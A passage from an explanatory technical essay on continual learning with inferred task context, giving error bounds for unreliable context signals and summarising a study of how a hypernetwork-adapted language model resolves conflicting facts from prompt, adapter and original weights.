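Step 4 trains the shared weights to be easy to adapt. Another version builds each task's weights by combining ten shared components and infers only the ten coefficients, whereas MetaBGD infers a complete set of weights.

These systems store no record of individual tasks. They keep the shared parameters with their standard deviations, a fixed starting point for the context, and the latest labelled batch, so their memory does not grow with the number of tasks. But training on new tasks can still overwrite what the shared parameters have learned. He and colleagues protect them with BGD, and write that online EWC or MAS could do the same job. The shared parameters no longer have to fit every old task directly, as long as they let a few gradient steps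 recover each old map.

Inferring the context recovered the old labels of permuted-label MNIST, and it also helped when the images did reveal the task. In a sequence of ten alphabets with 20 characters each, a single output layer with inferred context did about as well as BGD with a separate head for each alphabet. BGD with a single head scored zero on every alphabet but the last.

### When the signal is missing or wrong

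The error bound for conflicting tasks still applies to a network with context if x is replaced by everything the network has at test time. Write z for any information beyond the input, such as a label, a recent batch or a user's name. Then

error_A + error_B ≥ Σ_z ∫_D min(p_A(x, z), p_B(x, z)) dx

If z always identifies the task, one of the two densities is zero, so the bound is zero. If z is independent of the task, summing over z gives the old bound. An unreliable signal gives a bound in between. For example, if every input has a different label in each task and z indicates the wrong task 10% of the time, average accuracy can be at most 90%.

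A wrong signal can be worse than no signal. In the model θcx with θ = 1, the wrong value of c reverses the output and gives a loss of 2, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5. Setting θ = 1 therefore gives a lower average loss than predicting zero only if the signal is right more than three quarters of the time. If the signal is right 90% of the time, θ = 0.8 minimizes the average loss, at 0.18.

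Inferring the map from the previous batch always fails on the first batch after a switch. He et al. observe this as a sudden drop in accuracy at every change of task. If the two maps in the example alternate every N batches and inference is otherwise perfect, the average loss is 2/N. This is 0.02 for N = 100 but 0.5 for N = 4, which is no better than always predicting zero. If the maps alternate with every batch, inference from the previous batch picks the wrong map every time.

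Recent examples may also fail to show what changed. If only zeros and nines have swapped labels, a labelled picture of a three fits both maps. A batch of ten random digits contains no zero or nine about 11% of the time, so the learner has to guess or rely on what it inferred earlier. If labels stop arriving after deployment, the method has nothing from which to infer the current map.

### Competing answers in a language model

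Language models can now receive new facts through a hypernetwork. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied one such system, SHINE, with the model Qwen3-8B. SHINE's hypernetwork reads a text and generates an adapter, a small set of changes added to the language model's frozen weights.

Zheng and colleagues took 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly and wrote two false answers to each. They put one in the prompt and supplied the other through the adapter, so the prompt, the adapter and the original model each gave a different answer. They also recorded the probability the model originally assigned to the first token of the correct answer.

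| Source the answer followed | Share of answers | Original probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.1% | 0.84 |
| Adapter | 27.2% | 0.89 |
| Original weights | 8.8% | 0.96 |
| None of these | 7.0% | 0.89 |

The model was more likely to keep its original answer when its confidence in that answer had been very high. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Shuaizhi Cheng, Shi and Li that an adapter can fail to replace an old fact when the adapter's effect is too weak relative to how strongly the model encodes that fact.

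They then swapped the two false statements, putting the prompt's statement in the adapter and the adapter's in the prompt. Of the answers that had followed the prompt, 71% still did, while only 22% kept to the original statement, which was now in the adapter. Of the answers that had followed the adapter, 46% still did, while 40% kept to the original statement, which was now in the prompt. Overall, the choice depended more on whether a statement came from the prompt or the adapter than on what it said.

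The question didn't indicate whether the prompt or the adapter was current, so the model used the fact in the prompt as a rough default. This would give the wrong answer whenever the prompt contained outdated text and the adapter contained the correction.

Keeping facts in separate places also made them harder to combine. On questions that required chaining two facts, the model was right 80% to 83% of the time when one fact was in its original weights and the other in the prompt, but at most 3% of the time when one was in the original weights and the other in the adapter. With the first fact in the adapter and the second in the prompt, it answered 96% of questions correctly, but by matching the type of relation in the question, not by following the chain. Its accuracy fell below 2% when Zheng and colleagues added a second chain of facts with the same relations and different names.

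Zheng and colleagues could also change which source the model followed, the adapter or the prompt, by adding a shift to its internal activity. For each source, they averaged the shift its conflicting statement caused just before the answer, leaving out the part parallel to the original activity. Adding more of the adapter's average shift made the adapter's answer more probable and the prompt's less probable, while adding the prompt's shift favoured the prompt's answer. The added shift works like a context signal, but whoever applies it must already know which source to trust.
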